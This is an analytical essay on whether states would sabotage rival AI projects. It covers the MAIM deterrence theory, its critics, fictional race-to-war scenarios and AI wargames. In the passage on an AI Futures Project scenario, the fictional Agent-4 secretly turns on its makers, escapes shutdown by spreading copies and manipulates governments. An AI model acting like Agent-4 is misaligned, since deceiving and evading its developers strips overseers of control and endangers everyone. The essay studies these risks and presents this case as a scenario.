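The threat of sabotage also fails to deter a country that can protect itself, as China does with its isolated zone in AI 2027. Against such plans, Hendrycks and colleagues point out that no one can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building underground would take three to five times as long and cost far more, and a rival could attack during construction. Insiders and hackers would remain a danger even after the site opened.

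The simplest version of the standoff needs no treaty, but Hendrycks and Khoja list several ways to make it more stable. Governments could discuss which AI activities would provoke an attack and agree on which responses count as milder or more severe. They could also avoid fortifying their projects in ways that a rival would see as a drastic escalation, and eventually allow inspections of their data centres.

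### Delaney's three claims

The argument has several places where it could fail, and Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, separates them. Oscar Delaney is a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. For simplicity he makes the United States the leader and China the attacker, though he thinks Russia may have more reason to attack, since it can't otherwise compete in AI. He reduces MAIM to three claims and gives each a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true:

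1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States develops superintelligence and no other country has anything similar (about 70 percent).
2. China will then take action that delays American AI by at least six months (about 60 percent).
3. The United States will then back down rather than risk a world war (about 60 percent).

#### What China expects

The first claim depends partly on how fast AI improves. If progress is too sudden, China may notice too late, and if it is too slow, the American lead may never be large enough to threaten China's survival. Delaney thinks a transition lasting months to years would probably give China time to react.

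His main reason for doubt is nuclear weapons. Even an early superintelligence might not be able to disable every Chinese warhead, and a few dozen surviving warheads could still deter an American attack. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, an earlier critique that Delaney helped to write, makes a similar point about surviving nuclear forces and adds that theft would keep either rival from getting far ahead. By contrast, the Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) warns that nuclear forces may not offer lasting protection against a rival with much better AI. Nobody knows yet whether even an economic lead would last, and RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) allows for both a temporary gain and durable dominance.

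China's decision about sabotage will depend on what its leaders believe is at stake. Mazarr's early 2026 essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, says that, according to most reports, Chinese experts don't see a moment of profound disadvantage approaching. They see a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Hendrycks and Khoja had argued that Chinese analysts are probably as alert to the strategic stakes as American ones. That is a sensible assumption for an American planner, but Mazarr's account fits better with the fact that China has not so far made the national push that AI 2027 predicted.

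#### What China does, and how Washington responds

Delaney defends the second claim mainly by arguing that China couldn't trust the United States to leave its government alone. An American president could promise restraint, but once the United States had a decisive advantage, nobody could make a later president keep the promise. Delaney considers whether the United States could build its AI models to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, but doubts that it would restrict itself so tightly.

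China might still prefer to copy American advances and stay close behind, or it might fear American retaliation too much to act. Delaney's list of possible attacks starts with hacking, moves on to hired saboteurs and the assassination of researchers, and ends with missiles and nuclear weapons. He thinks each step is much less likely than the one before. His six-month threshold matters because the small cyberattacks that would be easiest for China to order might not cause that much delay.

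He bases the third claim on the American public's wish to avoid nuclear war and on the possibility of a bargain. If China attacked American projects while expanding its own, the United States would probably escalate. But if China were frightened enough to attack, it would probably also accept limits on its own AI in return for an American slowdown.

#### What the 25 percent measures

Multiplying the three figures gives

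0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25,

or a chance of about one in four that MAIM comes true. Delaney calls the claims largely independent, but he doesn't need that assumption, because each probability already supposes that the earlier claims hold. The same figures imply a chance of about 17 percent (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China does serious damage and the United States carries on anyway. That wouldn't have to end in war, but it is the outcome that the critics of MAIM fear.

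The 25 percent isn't quite the probability that deterrence works, because Delaney's second claim requires China to act. In the paper's best case, the United States foresees an attack and never makes its bid, so China has no reason to attack. Delaney does say that if Washington expected to be attacked and then back down, its best choice might be not to race, or at least not visibly.

Critics had confused the prediction that sabotage, or the threat of it, will stop the United States from developing superintelligence alone with the view that people should want this to happen. Delaney also separates the two. Someone who fears nuclear war could accept the prediction without wanting it to come true. Someone else could doubt the prediction and still want the United States to slow down because they think it would otherwise lose control of its AI.

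### The problem of hundreds of targets

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), three strategists at RAND, responded to the paper in the month it appeared. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, they examined MAIM as a plan for keeping the peace and found it dangerous. Mazarr later restated their main objections.

The most practical objection is that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A nuclear attack might do enough damage, but the attacker would risk its own destruction to prevent something that might never happen, so a rival has good reason to doubt that any leader would order one. If the threat of a smaller attack is believable only because the attack would do little harm, it won't deter a country that highly values superintelligence.

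Hendrycks and Khoja answer that AI development depends on billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres too large and hot to bury easily. They also think powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. A rival could still use the chips it already had.

Supporters and critics of deterrence by sabotage may have different goals for it in mind. Interrupting one training run might require hitting only a few sites, but stopping a whole country from doing advanced AI research would require hitting many more. MAIM seems to require something closer to stopping the whole country, especially against the United States, where several companies are within a month or two of the leader. A recursion, in which AI systems do the AI research, might also be harder to interrupt than a training run, since a company could spread those systems across many data centres.

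Most of this disagreement is factual. Analysts can count the important sites, estimate which ones an attacker could reach and work out how long repairs would take. These answers would change as companies build more data centres, so MAIM could be workable in some years and not in others.

### When to attack

Rehman and colleagues also objected that a rival's progress towards superintelligence would offer no obvious threshold for an attack. AI improves through a long series of new models and larger data centres rather than in one distinct event like a missile launch. Delaney describes how the United States could exploit this with salami tactics, taking steps so small that none gives China a clear reason to act.

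Hendrycks and Khoja propose the start of a recursion as the threshold for interfering. They say a rival would clearly be justified in interfering if a huge number of AIs were designing their successors without people. But outsiders would struggle to distinguish AIs that do nearly all of a company's research from AIs that do all of it.

Rivals might also have too little time to respond. *Refining MAIM*, a critique by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tests the proposal against standard conditions for deterrence, including a clearly communicated red line and a credible threat. Abecassis worries that a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections range from months to years, and that governments could set an earlier threshold with better monitoring.

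They also reply, more generally, that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. The generals have never said exactly how destructive, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. Laws also use vague words like "reasonable" and still influence what people do. Delaney says Russia doesn't know exactly what would get its aircraft shot down near NATO countries, but is more cautious there than it would otherwise be.

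These examples show that a government can deter without saying exactly what it would do. They are less useful for judging whether it would know when to act. If hackers shut down the grid, everyone notices, and a jet is either inside a country's airspace or outside it. But a research team can pass the most important milestone without causing any visible harm that day.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a threshold as vague as "AGI" wouldn't work. They expect governments to clarify their limits through talks and, if talks fail, through small attacks. An attack can show a rival that it has crossed a limit, but if the rival didn't know the limit existed, the threat of attack couldn't have deterred it from crossing, and the two sides are already in a crisis.

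### Whether spies would know enough

Even with a clear threshold, a government would have to know when its rival had crossed it. Rehman and colleagues doubted that intelligence would be reliable enough to justify starting a war. They feared that each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia" and that a misunderstanding could lead to an attack. Jason Ross Arnold likewise argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that reliable observation is harder than MAIM assumes and that a sudden breakthrough could surprise a rival.

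Mazarr points out that a country that reaches superintelligence before anyone attacks could use it to prevent an attack. A rival would therefore want to act early, while the project is still vulnerable, but that is when it would have the least evidence that the project was dangerous.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility is a danger in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They also think security at most AI companies is so lax that capable states can get a good view of what is going on. Hacktron's break-in at OpenAI in July 2026 suggests they are right about access. But a spy who copies a company's plans may not learn how capable the next model will be, because the company itself may not know.

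Their first reply is only partly convincing. A frightened government might attack even if no one had published a theory of deterrence, but a false alarm is more likely to lead to an attack if the government has already declared that it will sabotage dangerous projects and has prepared the means. Inspections would reduce that risk, but the two governments would have to agree to them first. Hendrycks and Khoja, who recommend inspections, think wary rivals would have little reason to accept them until they felt the pressure of possible sabotage. If that is right, the most dangerous period would come at the beginning, when each side had the means to attack but neither could yet check its suspicions.

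Two leaders could agree on the quality of the same intelligence report and still make opposite decisions about whether to attack, because how much evidence is enough is partly a matter of nerve. In September 2026, Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, said American agencies should assess what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures against a Chinese AGI project.

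### Losing the project either way

Rehman and colleagues also argue that the threat of sabotage might not deter a country even if attacks worked and spies could see everything. The country would lose its AI project whether it stopped voluntarily or carried on and was sabotaged. If the two losses are about equal, it may as well carry on and hope to avoid sabotage.

A little algebra shows how much this matters. Let V be the value of winning the race and q the chance that sabotage stops the project. Let C be any extra cost of being attacked, beyond the loss of the project itself, and H the value of holding back. Racing is the better choice if

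(1 − q)V − qC > H.

In the RAND strategists' case, C and H are both close to zero, so racing is the better choice unless sabotage is certain to succeed. With invented values of 100 for V and 10 for C, and H still at zero, the threat deters only if sabotage works more than 91 percent of the time. If C rises to 100, that threshold falls to 50 percent. If C stays at 10 but H rises to 30, perhaps because the rival agrees to hold back too, the threshold is about 64 percent.

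Hendrycks and Khoja dispute both zeros. A country that ignored warnings would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, even if no attack came, and would face increasingly severe measures if it continued. They also see sabotage as a way to bring governments to an agreement, which would make holding back more valuable. They argue that the threat would be useful even against a country determined to continue, because it could steer that country away from an intelligence recursion and towards less dangerous research.

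This is a reasonable answer, but it requires the other side to keep its part of the bargain. A country has little reason to hold back if it expects an attack anyway. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a game-theory study for RAND, first models the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does. In this model, mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but both countries choose sabotage. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or the chance to strike first makes the contest less stable.

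In that game, both sides sabotage each other, and neither can use sabotage to reward or punish the other's choices. When Root adds shared dangers such as misuse and loss of control to the model, he finds that they could create conditions for cooperation. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, go further and call mutual restraint the rational choice for each state. The difference shows how heavily the results depend on the values a modeller assigns to winning and to a disaster shared by both countries.

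### Resilience as the alternative

Mazarr thinks governments should stop threatening each other's AI altogether. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, and sooner in some fields than in others. A country might become much better at hacking, for example, long before it could turn scientific discoveries into new weapons. No single advance would then give a country complete dominance, so its rivals would have neither a strong reason nor an obvious moment to attack.

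His alternative, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, begins with formal commitments by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI. He admits there is too little trust for promises alone to work, so the United States would also watch foreign AI closely and keep investing to avoid falling far behind. Above all, it would make its society and AI industry harder to disable by spreading out, hiding, and defending important sites and by preparing to recover from attacks.

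He argues that MAIM reverses the lesson of the Cold War. Nuclear deterrence was stable because each side could survive a first strike and retaliate, so neither gained from striking first. MAIM requires each side's AI to stay vulnerable to a first strike. Hendrycks and Khoja had already rejected such comparisons, saying that MAIM is a form of pre-emption and only has to hold for some years, until governments can build something more stable. That explains why MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence, but it doesn't remove the advantage of striking first.

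Frelinger and Mueller (2026) reach a similar position in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means absorbing it and still being able to respond. Their plan would make the American AI industry more resilient and develop defences against an enemy's rapidly improving AI-enabled weapons. It is meant to help the United States avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and keep its options open afterwards, rather than to win the race or slow it.

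One attraction of the Rideout strategy is that the United States could begin it without Chinese agreement and without knowing exactly how close China was to AGI. The strategy might also help if China reached AGI first. A July 2026 RAND report on resilience argues that a country that loses the sprint to advanced AI could still pull ahead in the longer competition if it had even a modest advantage in managing AI's risks.

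The two camps give opposite advice about how to build AI. Delaney says that someone who prefers MAIM to an American race should want data centres in remote places, so that sabotage kills fewer people. They should also want companies to stop short of Level 5 security, so that rivals can monitor the work and use hacking instead of missiles. But a project that foreign spies can watch is also easier to steal from. Someone who prefers an American race should instead want protected data centres and training spread over many sites.

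If the United States chose resilience, China might see the new defences as preparation for a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja think this suspicion would be justified, because a country that fortifies its AI while refusing to negotiate gives its rivals good evidence of hostile intentions. They also think a hidden, heavily protected race invites panic. Mazarr proposes promises and openness about intentions to prevent that reaction, but hiding important sites would make the promises harder to check.

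The underlying factual dispute is about how quickly the transition to advanced AI would happen. If advanced AI spreads gradually and unevenly, Mazarr's plan looks much safer than a standing threat of attack. If one country could gain a decisive advantage within a few months, resilience might only delay that country's victory, and its rivals would be more tempted to act first. Mazarr accepts that leaders who believed in a sudden transition might be tempted to attack even if they were wrong.

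### How far leaders would go

Estimates of targets and speed can't establish whether China's leaders would order an attack on American soil. Delaney notes that nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct conflict. He says governments already treat cyberattacks as a normal part of their rivalry, but that missile strikes on civilian AI projects are far outside accepted behaviour. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that accepted behaviour changes, and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

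CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Stokes, appeared in late August. At an online event on 3 September, Stokes called on the government to consider diplomatic, espionage, cyber and kinetic measures, according to Lim Teck Ghee's critical column for Aliran, *Washington's AI insecurity is edging the world towards catastrophe* (2026). The proposal drew attention partly because he had served in the Obama administration, which Wilkins (2026) noted in the title *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*. An analyst's request that officials consider such measures is weak evidence that a president would use them, but it does show that a mainstream think tank will now discuss strikes on data centres in public.

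People also disagree about who would be the aggressor. Rehman and colleagues called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say that description fits the attempt to gain total dominance, and that disabling such a project would be self-defence. Intelligence could not settle this moral disagreement, but the disagreement would influence how leaders justified an attack and whether allies supported them. Beliefs about what AGI would offer matter too. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report that players in RAND's exercises who thought AGI gave a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response.

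It is at least as uncertain whether Washington would back down. China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little, so Delaney thinks American officials might mistake a real threat for a bluff. They might also refuse to give in because it would look weak, even if a deal was in the country's interest. A president could make backing down easier by presenting it as a response to America's own worries about AI safety. That would be much harder if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan. Delaney adds that further attacks on American AI sites would also seem less outlandish to China during such a war.

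## Written scenarios in which the race leads to war

In AI 2027, China's leaders consider war and decide against it. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a post by co-author Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, explains why a government losing the race might choose war. The post gives only his own views.

Alexander begins with nuclear weapons. If America has them and is willing to use them, and Russia has none, America wins every conflict. A Russian government that expects America to have the bomb next year can therefore surrender or try something desperate to destroy the American programme. Once America has the bomb, it can attack while Russia is still defenceless, or wait and accept a cold war between two nuclear powers. The mathematician John von Neumann wanted to attack in 1947. Alexander thinks the logic was sound, and that America held back because its leaders "weren't psychos".

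Alexander thinks true superintelligence would give the same kind of advantage. If everyone could see that the United States would have it three months before China, China might have to choose between accepting defeat and doing something dramatic, perhaps a kinetic strike on American data centres. In the best case, the danger would lead to a deal, such as a peaceful international AI project. He leaves readers to judge how likely that is.

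China's options are therefore war, a deal or surrender. This argument only works if Chinese leaders see the danger in advance. They would also have reason to expect whoever gets superintelligence first to use it right away, because the incentive to do so is strong. Alexander says a president wouldn't have to be ruthless to do this if superintelligence made a bloodless change of regime possible.

### Aschenbrenner's version of 2024

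Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a similar argument in June 2024. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that the incentives for first strikes will be "tremendous", at least initially. In a footnote, he explains that a country with superintelligence would still need time to turn it into physical power, such as impenetrable missile defences or swarms of drones. Until then, its rivals would have a strong incentive to disable the data centres running the superintelligence. Aschenbrenner therefore expects the danger to continue after superintelligence arrives, whereas Alexander is mainly concerned with the months before.

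Aschenbrenner cites the 1991 Gulf War as evidence that a technological lead could be decisive. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but an American-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could matter as much, because AI would compress decades of military research into a few years. He expects the leading country to be able to defeat nuclear deterrence, for example by finding submarines that no one can find today. If AI improved fast enough, he thinks a lead of a few months might be decisive.

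The war shows what better weapons can do once an army has them, but a country with a three-month lead in software would still have to build the weapons and train the crews, as the coalition had already done with its tanks and aircraft. In August 2026 CNAS argued that AGI would not automatically bring dominance, because a state would have to apply it to particular tasks at a reasonable cost and might sometimes fail. Aschenbrenner accepts that there would be many obstacles but thinks a billion superintelligent scientists would overcome them within years.

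To avoid a war, Aschenbrenner wants the United States to build a lead of about two years and then offer China a deal. America would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept limits on the spread of the technology. The offer would come once it is clear that America will win, partly to head off a last-ditch military attempt to sabotage Western projects. But that is also when China, as Alexander depicts it, has the best reason to attack, so an offer that came even a little late might be useless. "IV. The Project", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, also calls for the government to protect data centres against sabotage or outright attack.

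In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner noted that forecasts of AGI and of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan were converging on about 2027. Because Taiwan makes so many of the world's advanced chips, he compared the situation to a Cold War in which most of the world's uranium lay under Berlin. He saw a real chance that the last stage of the AI race would take place during a world war.

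### Invading Taiwan for its chips

Less than a week after *AI 2027* came out, a reader posted *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline*, which keeps the original's technical assumptions but changes the politics. In this version a trade war causes a depression, and by early 2026 America has lost most of its supply of Taiwanese chips. OpenBrain's growth slows, but China still can't keep up, because nearly all its chips are old or smuggled.

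In one scenario, China invades Taiwan in late 2026, a year or two earlier than it had planned. The United States stays out, partly because many American politicians care less about the island now that the US imports so little from it. The invasion mostly succeeds, but TSMC's engineers destroy their factory so that China can't use it. America and China both rush to build a replacement, which will take more than four years.

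AI research continues for a while with the chips that already exist. Chinese spies easily steal American breakthroughs and model weights, and DeepCent trains a model somewhat better than its best human researcher. The model makes research three times faster, far less than the company had hoped. By the end of 2027, neither country can build a much larger model, and progress has become very slow.

In this story, the loss of one factory slows AI far more than years of cyberattacks do in AI 2027, even though no state attacks an AI project. The loss also slows China, which started the war over chips but does not get them. OpenBrain still has the world's largest computing cluster. China benefits most from the American president's decision to limit the share of chips that OpenBrain may use, while China puts everything it has into AGI.

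A Chinese planner could have guessed that the factory might not survive an invasion. Keeping chips from the Americans would be a more convincing reason to destroy it, but in this story the Americans have already lost most of them. The author doesn't think the timeline is the most likely one and calls the title somewhat tongue-in-cheek. By early December 2026, neither the depression nor the invasion had happened.

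### A war that starts over something else

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that AI forecasters take too narrow a view of the causes of war, since most assume that any conflict over Taiwan would be largely about AI. In AI 2027, for instance, China contemplates an invasion or blockade only because of America's advantage in compute. But Xi Jinping has other reasons to act, such as his legacy and the fear that slower growth and an ageing population will weaken China. The Chinese military's goal of being ready by 2027 is also unrelated to AGI.

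When the post appeared, a prediction market put the chance of an invasion at about 22 percent by the end of 2027 and 37 percent before 2030. Together, these imply a chance of about 19 percent in 2028 or 2029 if China hasn't invaded by then. The author, who claims no expertise on China, thought the first figure a bit high and had bet accordingly. Markets on more limited conflicts gave higher odds. All these figures cover war for any reason, so they don't show how likely an attack on a data centre is.

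Later in the post, the author considers what would happen if American or Chinese leaders came to see AGI as decisive while already at war. He or she expects attacks on chip factories and data centres, assassinations and secret government AI projects, with little room for safety research. For example, China might use cyberattacks to disable American factories, and the United States would probably do the same to Chinese ones. The war would almost certainly slow AI by cutting off chips, and mutual sabotage could delay AGI further. It is less clear which country would be ahead, since both depend on Taiwan.

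A smaller conflict could instead speed up Chinese AI development without anyone attacking an American project. China might blockade Taiwan or seize some outlying islands, then agree to a settlement in exchange for looser export controls or access to TSMC's technology. An American government that didn't expect AGI might consider this a small concession for peace.

*AI 2027 versus World War 2027*, written during the 2026 war with Iran, imagines a war over Taiwan merging with the wars in Ukraine and Iran into a larger conflict. China would have an opportunity because American forces were busy elsewhere. The United States had already moved missile defences from South Korea to the Gulf. The author worries most about an outcome in which China takes Taiwan, economic warfare bursts America's AI bubble, and Chinese AI becomes the best in the world by 2030 or earlier.

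The post presents this as one possible future and doesn't explain how Chinese AI would escape the economic damage. An estimate published by Insurance Journal (2026) suggests it wouldn't, since China's economy would shrink by 11 percent in the first year of a war over Taiwan, compared with 6.6 percent for America's. American AI companies may depend more on investor confidence than Chinese ones do, but a commenter on the post argues that a halt in trade would severely hinder AI in both countries.

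Another commenter asked the AI 2027 team to revise its compute forecast to account for such a war. If the loss of Taiwan left the two countries with roughly equal compute, neither company would have a lead to give up if its AI turned out untrustworthy. This is a serious problem for AI 2027's slowdown ending, which depends on OpenBrain's advantage in compute.

### A losing United States

Most of these writers assume that China would be losing the race, but in *A 2032 Takeoff Story* the United States is. The author wrote the scenario over three Sundays and considers the endings weak, but calls it a very central story of how AI might develop. It splits in 2032 into a fast and a slow version, and war comes in the slow one, where China has time to use its factories and has far more robots than the United States. By 2034 China has overtaken the West in AI chips, and Chinese companies pay a fifth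 as much for them as American companies do.

At first the two governments sabotage each other's AI only when they are confident they can keep the sabotage secret. Then the United States decides it is going to lose and takes more risks. Its cyberattacks succeed for a few months before China discovers many of them. In response, China blockades Taiwan and uses its spies, who have penetrated American AI much more deeply than American spies have penetrated Chinese AI. The United States has moved much of its chip production home by then, but the blockade still cuts its supply of new AI chips by 40 percent.

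Sabotage slows both countries, and China stays in front. The United States is only four months behind when its intelligence agencies learn that China is close to superintelligence. It attacks data centres from inside China with smuggled drones and military robots. Some attacks succeed, but China still completes its training run. The new AI takes charge of almost a billion robots, builds air defences that can stop nuclear missiles, and sabotages America's own attempt at superintelligence. The United States threatens kinetic strikes but surrenders when it realises they would fail.

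The United States tries war first and surrenders when that fails. The escalation is easy to believe up to the drone attacks, because each move responds to the previous one and American leaders become less cautious as they lose. The surrender is harder to believe. A commenter points out that the United States could get around missile defences by hiding a nuclear weapon in a shipping container, and that China would need protection from every such weapon, including biological ones. The commenter expects a standoff, and notes that the United States decided not to invade North Korea in 1994. It was far stronger, but North Korean artillery could have destroyed Seoul.

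If that is right, a nuclear power losing the race has an option missing from Alexander's list. It could leave the rival's data centres alone and rely on its own nuclear weapons to deter an attack, as Delaney suggested China could.

### Iran attacks a data centre

In early 2026 the AI Futures Project published a variant of AI 2027 in which a country outside the main race strikes first. OpenBrain's Agent-4, which has secretly turned against its makers, lets Chinese hackers steal it. After the Americans shut it down, it spreads copies of itself around the world. More than a dozen governments, including those of Russia, Iran and India, start using it. Agent-4 tells them that America is set on permanent domination and will need less than a year to build superintelligence.

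By December 2027 the United States has narrowly regained the lead from China. Iran then attacks an American company's data centre in the United Arab Emirates with a drone swarm. Iran says it is acting in self-defence and will escalate until the United States halts its AI progress. Russia and China warn that further progress could justify a nuclear response.

The President is tempted to ignore the threats, but the Americans' own AI advises taking them seriously because, it argues, hostile AIs are influencing the other governments and don't fear retaliation the way human leaders do. The United States destroys much of Iran's drone infrastructure but goes no further. By the end of the month, the threat of war has led the main powers to sign a treaty that at first shuts down about 90 percent of the world's AI compute, which slows AI far more than the drones do.

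Daniel Kokotajlo found these events a little too fast and too optimistic, but he took them seriously because similar things often happen in his team's exercises. He thought the United States might have kept racing and won, or that a third world war might really have broken out. The choice of target seems more believable than the treaty, because attacking a site in the Emirates could let Iran damage an American AI project without firing on American soil. The motives of the governments in the scenario are weaker evidence about real governments, because a superhuman AI spends weeks persuading the fictional ones that they are in danger.

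### Would the losing side attack?

History doesn't support the simplest form of Alexander's argument. The Soviet Union was in the position of his imaginary Russia from 1945, when America first used nuclear weapons, until it tested its own bomb in 1949. It built that bomb, with help from spies, rather than surrendering or attacking, and America let its monopoly end. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because the Soviet Union had a huge army in Europe and four years to catch up, while a country facing superintelligence might have three months.

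Some researchers imagine a large lead without war. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a RAND paper by Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025), describes eight futures, chosen for their impact rather than their probability and revised after 26 interviews. In "The New '90s", America's rivals are more than a year behind in creating AGI and years behind in using it. That gap is much bigger than Alexander's three months, but the rivals are too weak to challenge American leadership. The scenario assumes this weakness, so it can't refute Alexander's argument, but his argument leaves out the possibility that a country far enough behind has lost the means to attack by the time it has the strongest reason to.

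Two of RAND's eight futures, "Mushroom Cloud Computing" and "The Corked Bottle", end with AI development halted. A single actor controls development in the first, while in the second there are several, and an AI accident persuades them to sign a treaty. The United States and China both evade the treaty and watch each other for signs of a breakthrough, but remain at peace. Pavel and colleagues describe this situation as stable for now but always close to tipping into mutual destruction. A treaty may therefore only postpone the choice between war and surrender.

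A losing government would also have to know that it was losing, and critics of MAIM doubt that spies could reliably find this out. In "Racing Toward Clarity", an essay in Perry World House's collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that developing AGI faster could make the world more stable. Her title suggests that she sees uncertainty as a large part of the danger. Yet Alexander's losing government also needs clarity before it attacks. If nobody could tell who was three months ahead, leaders might attack out of mistaken fear, but they might also wait and hope.

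A simple model shows how demanding the step from a decisive lead to an attack is. Let L be the loss a country would suffer if its rival gained complete dominance, and b the probability its leaders give to that outcome if they do nothing. Let s be the chance that an attack prevents it, and K the cost of the war that follows. Attacking is the better choice if

s × b × L > K.

Suppose a war would do 40 percent as much harm as complete defeat. Leaders who put the chance of defeat at 70 percent would attack if they thought the attack had more than a 57 percent chance of working. Leaders who put it at 30 percent would never attack, even if success were certain, because the war would do more harm than it could be expected to prevent. The more frightened leaders would also never attack if they trusted a deal that promised to halve the harm of losing the race.

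The chance of success, s, may be low in practice. A strike that delays the leader by two months doesn't save a country that is three months behind. The attacker also has to keep its own project running while the victim retaliates, and if the war destroys Taiwan's chip factories, both projects suffer. A government would have to weigh all this quickly. In RAND's exercises, Predd and colleagues found that the more aggressive responses would have required bypassing the US government's normal decision-making process.

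A country already at war has less to lose by attacking data centres, because it has already suffered much of the harm that an attack would otherwise bring. If the attack would add only 10 percent of L to its losses from the war, the leaders who put the chance of defeat at 30 percent would attack for a one-in-three chance of success. They wouldn't need to be convinced that superintelligence was coming. Attacks on AI are therefore more believable as part of a war over Taiwan that starts for other reasons than as a sudden strike by a country that is three months behind. The added losses would be much greater if bombing the other country's mainland risked a nuclear war that the two sides had so far avoided.

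## Race games in which the losing side uses force

In free-play games about the AI race, the losing side quite often uses force. In 2022 Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, began a planning process in which officials took the sides of the United States and China in such games in the White House Situation Room. The details are classified, according to TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*, so the best public evidence comes from two games that researchers designed: Intelligence Rising and the AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise.

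### How Intelligence Rising works

Intelligence Rising grew out of an unstructured role-play that researchers in Oxford and Cambridge tried in 2017. Eight to 12 people usually play, in four teams: the United States, China and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. A full game takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI*. *Intelligence Rising*, a page by CSER, one of the Cambridge research centres behind the game, describes a story that spans a decade. Each turn covers two years.

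On every turn, a team divides its research effort among AI projects and picks up to two policy actions, which can be anything the players think of. Gruetzemacher and colleagues set the limit of two to make attention scarce. Teams commit to their choices without knowing what the others have chosen, and the facilitator then works out all the results together. The results depend partly on four numbers for each team: its budget and its soft, hard and cyber power.

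Teams advance through four levels of AI technology by doing research. The highest is what the designers call radically transformative AI, which would change human life as much as farming or the steam engine did.

A team can keep a policy action or a research project secret, and the facilitator then decides the outcome in private. For example, if the Chinese team orders hackers to break into Alphabet and copy its research, the facilitator considers each side's cyber power and rolls dice. Alphabet and the American government can use an action to pool their cyber power in defence, but the hackers may still succeed, depending on the roll.

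Dice rolls also determine whether a team's transformative AI is safe. Each team that deploys one rolls separately, and a single unsafe AI causes a bad ending. If each AI had a 70 percent chance of being safe (an invented figure), the chance of avoiding a bad ending would be 70 percent with one team deploying, 49 percent with two, and 34 percent with three. Under these rules, a theft that lets a second team deploy lowers that chance even if the thief is as careful as the victim.

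### What happened in 43 games

Gruetzemacher and colleagues reviewed 43 games, totaling almost 200 hours of play, held between September 2020 and July 2024. The theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was one of the most common events. Both governments and companies hacked, though governments did so more, and some teams used older methods such as bribing a rival's employees. Victims were often surprised to learn late in the game that a rival had what they had spent hours building.

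Cyber power mattered more as a game went on. Early on, teams used it to steal or disrupt research. By the last turns it was often decisive, and occasionally one side became so strong in it that the game ended before anyone had built transformative AI. By then the companies had usually sided with their own governments. The players of the Chinese government and the Chinese company tended to spend most of the game at the same table, though nobody had told them to. Surprisingly often, one of these blocs led in cyber power while the other led in AI, so the first had the means and the motive to steal from the second.

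After a late theft, some games escalated to further cyberattacks or military force, and some moved to hurried negotiations. In others, nobody responded, so both blocs deployed their AI and rolled to determine whether it was safe.

Military force also usually came near the end of the games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call it "bad losers" when the bloc in second place attacks to stop the leader from getting transformative AI. Military conflict included troop deployments, autonomous weapons and, in a few cases, nuclear weapons. The facilitators never saw military conflict improve an ending. Data centres were destroyed, safety research was lost, and anyone who still had a working project had a strong reason to deploy quickly.

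The facilitators think that unless a treaty already guarantees the runner-up's independence, it sees the leader's AI as a threat to its existence, so it attacks. They came to see such guarantees, for democratic and undemocratic governments alike, as critical to a good outcome. Delaney's doubts about whether China could trust an American promise also apply here, and the facilitators admit that they don't know how to make a guarantee binding.

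States also sometimes launched a kinetic attack because they feared an accident, as the leading companies in the other country were neglecting safety. This was more common for China, when the race had narrowed to two American companies that were cutting corners to beat each other. The Chinese players had reason to worry, because in almost every game the facilitator explicitly offered the winning team the chance to delay deployment over safety, and no team took it.

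These games were all played before Hendrycks and colleagues published their theory of deterrence by sabotage in March 2025, so the players weren't acting it out. Even so, a country that was about to lose would try to sabotage the leader's project, which is roughly the first half of the theory. The games show less of the second half, in which the leader foresees the attack and holds back. The facilitators say that an attack is a predictable response to one side's pursuit of transformative AI, yet teams kept pursuing it. This is some evidence against deterrence, though the players had nothing real to lose.

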